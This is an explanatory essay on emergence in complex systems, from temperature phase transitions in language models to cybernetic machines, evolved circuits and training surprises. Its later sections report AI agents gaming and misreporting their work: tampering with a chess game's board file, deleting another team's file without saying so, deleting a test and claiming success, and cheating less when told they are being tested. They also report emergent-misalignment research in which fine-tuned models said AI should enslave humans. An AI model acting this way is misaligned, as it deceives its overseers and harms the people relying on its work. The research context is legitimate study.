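A phase transition is a sharp change in a large system when some quantity crosses a particular value, as when a magnet loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. At the critical point of some transitions, correlations between distant parts follow a power law, so they shrink by the same factor every time the distance doubles. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), claiming that a system has such a transition involves a control variable and an order parameter, such as magnetisation, that changes with it and shows power-law scaling near the transition.

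Human language has correlations of roughly this kind, so some physicists suspect that it lies at a critical point. Unlike English itself, an open language model has an adjustable temperature, which controls how widely it spreads probability across possible next tokens. Such models repeat themselves at low temperatures and produce gibberish at high ones.

In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) generated 10,000 texts at each temperature and length with Pythia-160M, a small open model. They labelled each word by its part of speech and measured how the correlation between proper nouns changed with the distance between them. At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero as the distance grew. At 1 it fell as a power law, and at 1.6 it fell faster.

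They also added up the correlations over the whole text. Below a temperature of about 1, the total grew in proportion to the length of the text, and above it the total stopped growing. The same pattern appeared in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models of five other languages. It appeared after about 100 steps of training.

Nakaishi and colleagues also take the model's closest fit to human text, near T = 1, as evidence that language is critical. This part of the argument is weak because training fits the model's probabilities to human text at exactly T = 1, so a well-trained model should do best around there whether or not there is a phase transition.

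Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) used a looser definition in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, counting any sudden shift in behaviour as a phase transition. They gave the smaller Pythia-70M the beginning of a sentence, generated 20,480 continuations at each temperature, and measured how quickly the mix of continuations changed as the temperature varied. It changed fastest at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5, which separated frozen, sensible and random behaviour. Each continuation was only ten tokens long, so the test could not detect correlations across a long text.

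Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, looked for temperatures that avoid both repetition and gibberish. He counted a text as repetitive if its phrases repeated more than those in 95% of human passages, and as incoherent if it was harder for a second language model to predict than 90% of human passages. At T = 0.8, 82% of GPT-2's texts and 71% of Pythia-160M's passed both tests. At 0.6 and 0.9, fewer than 25% did.

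The boundaries in these three studies do not agree:

| Study | Model | Frozen or mostly repetitive below | Random or mostly incoherent above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Farid | GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Farid | Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Nakaishi and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 1 | 1 |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Farid's window would also widen or narrow if he chose different cut-offs.

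His work on repetition explains why the lower boundary moves. In a loop, the repeated token scores higher than its best competitor by some gap, and at low temperatures the chance of escaping in one round depends mainly on e^(−gap/T). In GPT-2, the gap grows during the first few rounds and then levels off at a median of about 4.2. At that gap, e^(−gap/T) is about 0.0002 at T = 0.5 and about 0.015 at T = 1, which is 67 times larger. Because the gap stops growing, the model will leave any loop if the text goes on long enough.

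A typical GPT-2 loop has an even chance of surviving one more round at a temperature of 0.67, and of surviving 1,024 rounds at 0.40. Over 16 rounds, this even-chance temperature rises with model size, from 0.43 in Pythia-70M to 0.64 in Pythia-1B. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* reported in 2025 that models of different sizes share the same critical temperature, but it examined where text turns into nonsense, not how models escape from loops.

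Larger and newer models still have trouble with repetition in some conditions. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that models given very long documents were more likely to generate text endlessly at a temperature of 0. In 8 of the 10 affected models, the problem became less common with each increase in temperature, from 0 to 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. It almost disappeared with shorter documents of 32,000 tokens.

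Farid also gave 18 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. It reached the answer in 28% of cases at T = 0.2, 61% at T = 0.6 and 22% at T = 1. At T = 0.2, it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words until it ran out of space. With so few problems, the location of the peak is uncertain.

### Power laws without a critical point

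Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, tested whether power laws require a special temperature. They invented languages in which a text grows like a family tree. In the main one, a single symbol produces two, each of those produces two more, and so on, reaching 1,024 symbols after ten generations. They could calculate the exact probability of every next symbol, so their results didn't depend on an imperfectly trained model. Correlations stayed close to a power law at every temperature they tried, with no sign of a critical point.

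A simplified version with two symbols shows why. Each step on the path through the tree between two symbols multiplies their correlation by some number q below 1. Doubling their distance in the text adds about two steps, one up the tree and one down, which multiplies the correlation by q². If q = 0.8, the correlation falls by 36% with every doubling, which is a power law. Changing the temperature changes q but not the shape of the tree.

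The power laws in human language are therefore not enough to show that it is critical. However, Kühn and Rosenow do not rule out a phase transition in real language models. Nakaishi and colleagues have evidence beyond the power law, since the correlations they measured levelled off at low temperatures, which did not happen in the invented languages. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) found that richer invented languages have transitions at some settings and none at others.

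A close numerical match with physics can be misleading evidence of a critical point. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured how the peak in a group's response to temperature grew with the group's size. For one language model, the exponent was about 1.75, the same as in a standard model of a magnet. But there was no critical point, and the match came from a bias in the language model that faded quickly as the temperature rose.

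### Measured boundaries and figures of speech

The different uses of "edge" have very different support:

| Use of "edge" | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Art between order and disorder | A figure of speech, because nobody has measured a boundary |
| A critical λ in cellular automata | A boundary in one class with infinitely many states, but only a rough trend in ordinary automata |
| The best automata for training language models | A figure of speech, because the best complexity depends on the later material |
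| The temperature at which loops stop | A measured boundary, but one that moves with text length and model size |
| A critical temperature for generated text | The best candidate for a true phase transition, though the main evidence comes from small models |

None of these experiments recorded what anyone expected to happen, so they are only indirect evidence about surprise. Extreme order can also be surprising when people expect disorder, as with twenty heads in a row or the highway of Langton's ant.

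## Machines that found their own means to a set goal

Conway and Langton wrote down every step their systems would take without knowing where those steps would lead. A designer can instead state the result and leave the steps open. A thermostat leaves little room for surprise, because it can only switch the heating on or off to reach the set temperature. A machine with more options may reach its goal in a way its designer never considered. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, began building such machines in Britain in the 1940s.

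### Ashby's homeostat and Walter's tortoises

The psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the homeostat as a model of how a brain adapts. It had four identical electrical units, each connected to the others and each with a needle on top that swung left or right with the current it received. Soler-Adillon and Penny describe how it worked:

1. While a unit's needle stays within 45 degrees of the centre, the unit keeps its circuit settings.
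2. If the needle swings further, the unit switches at random to different settings.
3. The switch alters what the unit sends to the others, which may push their needles out of range and make them switch too.
4. The switching continues until all four needles stay in range at the same time.

Ashby set the homeostat's goal, which was to keep its needles in range, and the machine switched its settings at random until it reached some that worked. Nees's drawing programs used every random number they were given, whereas the homeostat kept only the settings that met the goal. An observer could therefore expect it to settle eventually without knowing which settings it would end up with. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, admired the idea of an "unpurposeful random mechanism which seeks for its own purpose". That phrase seems to give the machine too much credit, since Ashby had supplied the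 purpose.

The neurophysiologist Grey Walter presented two robotic "tortoises" called Elmer and Elsie in 1948. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor, and motors for crawling and steering. A tortoise wandered until its sensor picked up a light, steered towards it, and turned away once the light became too bright. If it hit an obstacle, it made small bumping movements until it was free. When its battery ran low, the circuit made it head for the brightest light it could find. Walter kept a bright light in the hutch where the tortoises recharged, so they could find their way back even though the circuit held no information about the hutch.

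Walter wanted the tortoises to have some of the uncertainty of animal behaviour, but they still surprised him. When he mounted lights on them, a tortoise in front of a mirror kept approaching its reflection and then avoiding it, rather like an animal that recognises its own kind. It did this because the reflected light attracted it from a distance and repelled it up close. Walter had designed both responses but had not worked out their combined effect in front of a mirror.

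### Pask's Musicolour and electrochemical ear

Gordon Pask first demonstrated his Musicolour machine in 1953. It picked up a musician's playing through a microphone and projected coloured shapes onto a screen. Pask fixed the set of shapes, but in later versions the link between sounds and shapes changed during the performance. If the musician kept repeating something to get a particular response, the machine stopped responding, which encouraged the musician to try something new. Performers found it almost hypnotic. Audiences were sometimes disappointed because they could not follow the connection and the lights looked random.

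The Musicolour could only choose among shapes that Pask had supplied. In his electrochemical devices, he tried to leave even the sensors unspecified. When he passed a current through electrodes in solutions of metal salts, threads of iron grew from the electrode tips and formed new connections where they met. After about half a day of training, a device could respond to sound or to magnetic fields, although nobody had built it a microphone or a magnetic sensor. This is the only artificial system that Cariani accepted as a case of creative emergence.

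The evidence for this well-known result is limited. Pask called the device an ear, and Soler-Adillon and Penny cite his account for its ability to tell two frequencies apart. For the 1958 date of the working demonstration, and for the claim that the device determined what it reacted to "independent of the designer", they rely on Cariani's much later essay *To evolve an ear*. They also note that the exact chemical mixtures remain obscure, which makes the result hard to replicate.

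Cariani's phrase is also slightly overstated. Pask chose the goal by training the device to respond to sound, but he left open the physical structure that would achieve it.

### Evolution on a chip

Artificial evolution, the method behind Packard's genetic algorithm, replaces the homeostat's pass-or-fail condition with a scoring rule, usually called a fitness function. The designer writes this rule and defines the form candidates can take, but does not write the candidates themselves.

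Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used this method to design an electronic circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He worked with a chip whose logic cells and connections can be changed by loading a new string of bits. *Creatures from primordial silicone*, a magazine article on the experiment, says that the task looked impossible for a human designer with only 100 cells. Each cell reacts within billionths of a second, but the tones repeat only every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second, and the chip had no clock to time them.

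McDaniel, in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, a set of slides about the experiment, gives the settings:

1. Start with 50 strings of 1,800 bits, each of which describes a circuit.
2. Load each string onto the chip, play the tones and score the output.
3. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation.
4. Choose parents for the other 49 places by rank, so that the best string can expect twice as many offspring as the middle one.
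5. Combine two parents with a probability of 70%, then flip each bit with a probability of 0.15%, which changes 2.7 bits per string on average.
6. Go back to step 2.

*Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?* reports that the circuit was working well after about 3,500 rounds. That is roughly 175,000 tests. There are 2^1800 possible strings, a number with 542 digits, so the search tried almost none of them and relied on selection to lead it towards good ones.

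In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) explains that he deliberately let evolution go beyond conventional design methods. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), the resulting circuit needed no clock or external components, and some cells that looked unnecessary turned out to be essential. A few of these cells had no path to the rest of the working circuit, but the circuit performed worse when they were held at a constant value. They presumably acted through some physical effect in the silicon that a circuit diagram doesn't show.

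Thompson got the behaviour he asked for, and only the means were surprising. But his score measured performance on a real chip in his laboratory, so it did not reward circuits for being able to work on other chips.

### Falling over instead of walking

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to drive their joints. He wanted them to walk, swim, jump and follow a light. For walking, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and he hoped for limbs or snake-like movements. The early winners were tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some turned somersaults to carry their speed further. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed, and later creatures found other ways to move. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues,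 2018) includes this story and many others from researchers in the field.

Peter Krcah bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most winners were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures' scores rose nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw creatures made of large blocks balanced on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

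GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores them by how many tests they pass, also produced unintended solutions. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. One repair passed by making the program always return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of the way the tests were written, every candidate then received a perfect score.

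Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. Ofria found that his test always used the same inputs. Mutants that stopped copying when they received those inputs passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment.

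Ofria made the test inputs vary as they did in the main environment, but that didn't fully work either. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and some organisms now performed those tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the main environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

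Other cases in the collection follow the same pattern:

| Task | What counted as success | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Swim | Speed through the water | Rapid twitching of small body parts, which exploited errors in the simulated physics |
| Stop an aircraft on a carrier | Low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot | Forces so large that the stored number rolled over to zero |
| Win at five-in-a-row on an endless board | Games won | A move so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory |
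| Design a set of lenses | The formal optical specification | A design with one lens more than 20 metres thick |

Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. It shows that such surprises happen in many kinds of experiment, but not how often. Based on their experience, they think a mismatch between the score and the goal is probably the most common source of surprise in the field. They also warn that a loophole tends to look obvious once someone has explained it.

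### Why a search finds what its author left out

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose that a designer wants creatures that can travel, and scores them as Sims first did, by average speed over ten seconds. What the designer really cares about is how far a creature gets in ten minutes. There are three candidate behaviours:

| Behaviour | Score: average speed over 10 seconds | True value: distance after 10 minutes |
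|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 0.1 metres per second | 60 metres |
| Walk | 0.3 metres per second | 180 metres |
| Fall over, from a height of 10 metres | 0.5 metres per second | 5 metres |

When a ten-metre tower falls over, its centre moves from 5 metres above the ground to about 5 metres to one side, an average of 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds. The tower gets the highest score even though it is the worst design for the intended goal.

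The score ranks shuffling and walking correctly, so a designer who pictured only those two would have no reason to distrust it. But the search picks the highest-scoring behaviour it can reach, even if nobody pictured it. If the designer lets each creature settle first, the tower scores zero and the walker scores highest. That corrects the ranking for these three behaviours only, and a fourth could make the ranking wrong again, as Krcah found.

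A longer search is more likely to find a flaw in the score. Suppose one behaviour in 10,000 exploits such a flaw, and a search tries behaviours at random. The chance of finding at least one of them is 1 − 0.9999^20, or about 0.2%, after 20 tries, and 99.3% after 50,000. A designer who checks a few examples by hand will therefore usually see nothing wrong, even if the full search is almost certain to find the flaw.

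Evolution builds on small improvements, which can make loopholes easier to find than they would be by random search. Each extra centimetre of height makes a falling tower slightly faster, whereas a partly formed leg may be useless. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than achieving what the researcher wanted.

This surprise has a different source from that of Langton's ant. Predicting the ant's highway from its rule takes a long calculation, but anyone asked whether a tall tower would fall over could have answered at once. Nobody had asked Sims that question, and a sceptical colleague might have raised it. A faster computer or a better theory of prediction would not have helped him much.

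Experts leave out some requirements because they seem too obvious to state. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. They corrected the model, but the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. GenProg's researchers had more success. Changing the score or banning certain actions eventually produced working programs, though a score that works in one search may still fail in the next.

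### Language agents that game their tasks

Specification gaming means satisfying a goal as stated, but in a way its author did not intend. With language agents, it can begin in training, if a flawed reward favours a shortcut, or during a single task, when an agent tries several approaches and keeps one that seems to work. Unlike Sims's creatures, an agent can often read and change the files that define its own task.

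In 2025, the research group Palisade told language models to win a game of chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarises the results. OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and it never won a normal game. The earlier o1-preview attempted this in 36% of 123 runs. The experiment measured what the models did when they had no realistic way to win fairly, which is a harder test than most ordinary tasks.

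The security company Gray Swan has tested agents in a wider range of situations. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan also counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scorer or crosses a boundary it should respect.

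The rates below come from Gray Swan, Faisal and the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 (East Money), in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
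| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Small differences mean little, because the margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%, and the top of that range is just below Gemini 4 Neon's rate. But margins of that size can't explain the difference between 4% and 60%.

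### Whether cheating is inevitable

Models that face the same 25 scenarios cheat at very different rates, so a flawed task alone is not enough to make a capable agent cheat. Even among Google's models, rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%. This suggests that the rate depends heavily on how developers build and train a model, though the comparison does not show what they changed.

Sims's procedure used only the score, so it could not select a walker over a tower that scored higher. A language agent brings habits from its training to a new task and can also read instructions. Gaming is almost inevitable when a long search is guided only by a flawed score. The same applies to training, and East Money mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. This does not mean that every trained agent will exploit every flawed task.

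Every listed model still cheated in some runs. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, and the runs are independent, it has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. Ordinary work probably gives agents fewer incentives to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, but companies run agents far more than 100 times. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% of them. In one case, an agent asked to update a set of tests deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that the conversion was complete.

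Low rates in a test may also be misleading if a model behaves differently when it knows about the test. In a tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to take a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on a single environment, so it can't show that Gray Swan's figures are too low. But it raises the problem Ofria had, that passing a test is weak evidence if the behaviour changes outside it.

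*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol, based on 475 runs per model. The rates did not steadily rise or fall from one version to the next, and according to CyberScoop, AISI found no relationship between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated.

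AISI's definition of cheating includes actions that the rules explicitly ban. Those cases differ from Sims's falling towers, because nothing in his program ruled out falling over. An agent that breaks an explicit rule has not found a gap in its instructions, so incomplete specification cannot be the whole explanation.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested how much explicit bans reduce cheating by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed the prohibited actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure. The instructions seemed to increase cheating in four models, though each model had only 23 runs under each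 set, so some of those increases could be chance. CyberScoop reports that AISI's researchers think the cheating comes from the techniques developers use to train and align the models.

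## Abilities and dispositions that language models acquired in training

If AISI's researchers are right that training techniques cause cheating, then developers gave their agents a habit that nobody programmed. This can happen because developers design a language model's training but don't set its weights themselves. They can therefore be surprised by what the model learns in training as well as by what it later does. Training can produce abilities, such as adding numbers, and dispositions, such as a liking for goblins.

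The initial stage of training aims only to lower the loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p is 0.9, it is 0.11. The average loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that these curves, known as scaling laws, span more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers can use them to forecast a large model's loss from smaller models, but they can't tell from that forecast whether the model will be able to add numbers.

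### Abilities missing from smaller models

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They collected dozens of examples in which models below a certain size did no better than guessing and models above it did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the improvement.

Three-digit addition is a typical case. Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

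In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example first. This result misled its developers, who suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the major changes they had proposed.

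### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring method. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

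| Accuracy per token | Accuracy for the whole answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

A large improvement in per-token accuracy, from 0.5 to 0.8, barely raises the whole-answer score, while an increase from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it by 55 percentage points. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 has about a 91% chance of getting every answer wrong, so it appears unable to do the task.

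Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in arithmetic ability among models from the GPT-3 family depended on how that ability was measured. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in a different way. A model usually gets full marks for giving the correct option the highest probability, and no marks otherwise. With two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the score on a question from 0 to 1. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either this scoring method or exact matching. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple-choice marks with the Brier score,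 a measure of forecast accuracy.

The addition figures fit this account fairly well. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, whole-answer accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would imply per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Whole-answer accuracy rises by about 6 points per doubling of model size at first and 19 later, while per-digit accuracy rises by about 19 at first and 13 later, so the late acceleration disappears. This check is rough because some sums have four digits and errors are not really independent.

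### What the scoring argument leaves open

A sum with one wrong digit is useless, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying improvement is gradual. The same is true for an agent that has to complete ten steps correctly in a row.

Explaining a jump afterwards is also easier than forecasting it. Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring by exact match could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the correct answers as model size increased, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this how large a model had to be before its score rose.

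Continuous measures do not always remove the threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On two collections of exam questions, accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer and the Brier score all started to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. Such a threshold is less dramatic than a sudden leap, but the choice of scoring method does not explain it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that several continuous measures jumped at the same time.

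Schaeffer and colleagues have therefore explained many of the published jumps in ability, but probably not all of them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still describes the sudden appearance of these abilities as contested.

### Emergence as a simpler internal description

Krakauer and colleagues think that emergence requires a new and simpler description that still predicts what a system will do. A sudden rise in a language model's scores is neither required nor enough. Engineers, for example, can predict how water flows from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking any molecule. To show that a language model's ability is emergent, researchers would have to find a comparably small set of internal quantities that explains it.

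They list five conditions and say that emergence typically involves at least some of them:

- **Scaling:** adding more parts produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organisation.
- **Compression:** the system uses compressed internal representations to work better or more efficiently.
- **Novel bases:** the system develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
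- **Generalisation:** what the system learned from one task helps it with different ones.

Training makes these conditions harder to establish. Nobody designed or trained a quartz crystal to produce a voltage when squeezed, but training adjusts every weight in a language model using an enormous amount of human knowledge. If training programs an ability in piece by piece, Krakauer and colleagues would not call the result emergent. Such an ability could still appear suddenly, just as a computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last line.

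One candidate for real emergence is OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. However, a later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to predict moves.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, defends a broader view. His argument runs roughly as follows:

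1. Each artificial neuron in a network performs a simple operation that people understand completely.
2. The neurons interact in nonlinear ways, and training is extremely sensitive to its starting point. Changing one initial weight by about 10^−10 can affect the result as much as choosing all the weights afresh.
3. Nobody can therefore derive a model's abilities from the behaviour of its neurons. The only way to find out is to train it, much as Bedau's weak emergence requires simulation.
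4. The abilities are therefore emergent, whether they appear suddenly or smoothly.

He also has a good objection to the 2022 definition. If developers had built only large models, there would be no smaller ones to compare them with, so nobody could call any ability emergent by that definition, even though the large models would have the same abilities.

The argument is weakest in the move from step 2 to step 3. Sensitivity to the starting weights makes the exact final weights unpredictable, but it doesn't make the overall loss unpredictable, or scaling laws could not work. Some abilities may be predictable in the same way. Havlík's conclusion also applies to almost everything a network learns, including his own example of recognising cats, so it does little to distinguish one ability from another.

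Krakauer and colleagues' standard is more useful because researchers can test it. They can look for a simple internal representation, alter it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But an ability may fail the test only because nobody has found the right description yet.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known surprise about a disposition came from fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer was code with a security flaw, and nothing in the training data mentioned the flaw.

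As expected, the model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged about 20% of the answers to be misaligned, meaning that they clashed badly with human values, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some included the claim that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers had selected the questions, so these figures do not show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

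They called this "emergent misalignment" and compared several kinds of training data:

| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | Broad misalignment |
| Secure code | No similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for teaching | No similar misalignment |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | More compliance with such requests, but no similar misalignment |
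| Number sequences from a model told to be evil | Misalignment, strongest when questions resembled the training data |

The teaching comparison is the most informative because the code is identical and only the request differs, so learning to write insecure code is not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to show, since slipping flaws into someone's program looks malicious, unlike supplying them on request.

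### Why narrow training spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence that the training strengthens a kind of character already present in the model (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. Among 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment.

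The same effect appeared in models trained with a reward for wrong answers. A reward is only a number and contains no villainous text to imitate, which suggests that the model already had the persona. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find where such features come from by searching a million web documents from a training collection for text that matched them. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that strengthening them again can realign the model.

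*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to narrow training eroding a model's earlier safety training. Erosion may contribute, but it cannot be the main cause in models without safety training, and some of those show the effect too. Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found it in a model that had not been through post-training, although they had to put their questions inside a programming task because the model answered everything with code.

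The most direct challenge to the persona account comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, who think the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They tested this in four steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, run the original model on the training examples and on 822 other prompts, and record its internal activity.
2. Measure how far each prompt's activity lies from the average for the training examples.
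3. Fine-tune the model.
4. Score how evil its answers to the 822 prompts are.

Prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between evilness and distance from the training data was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Changing only the format of the data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

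These correlations look stronger than they would for single prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer of the network. The method predicts which prompts will draw the worst answers, which is different from predicting that insecure code would make a model hostile.

Li and colleagues report that models instructed to act evil show no such pattern, with an average correlation of only −0.08. Individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, however, so at least one instructed model behaved much like the fine-tuned ones. A second result is stronger evidence against a single villainous persona common to all these models. Li and colleagues took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's misaligned answers rose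 from 4.5% to 15.3%.

Both accounts could be partly right. Fine-tuning might strengthen a persona mainly in situations that resemble the training data, and different data might strengthen different personas.

It is also uncertain how easily this misalignment can be reversed. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and eliminated the misalignment by training it on about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery, but traces most of it to a difference in answer length in the training data. Once the lengths matched, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. This finding is a reason to check such details before calling the problem easy to fix, though it does not refute the OpenAI result, which came from a different model.

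### Emergence or unexpected generalisation

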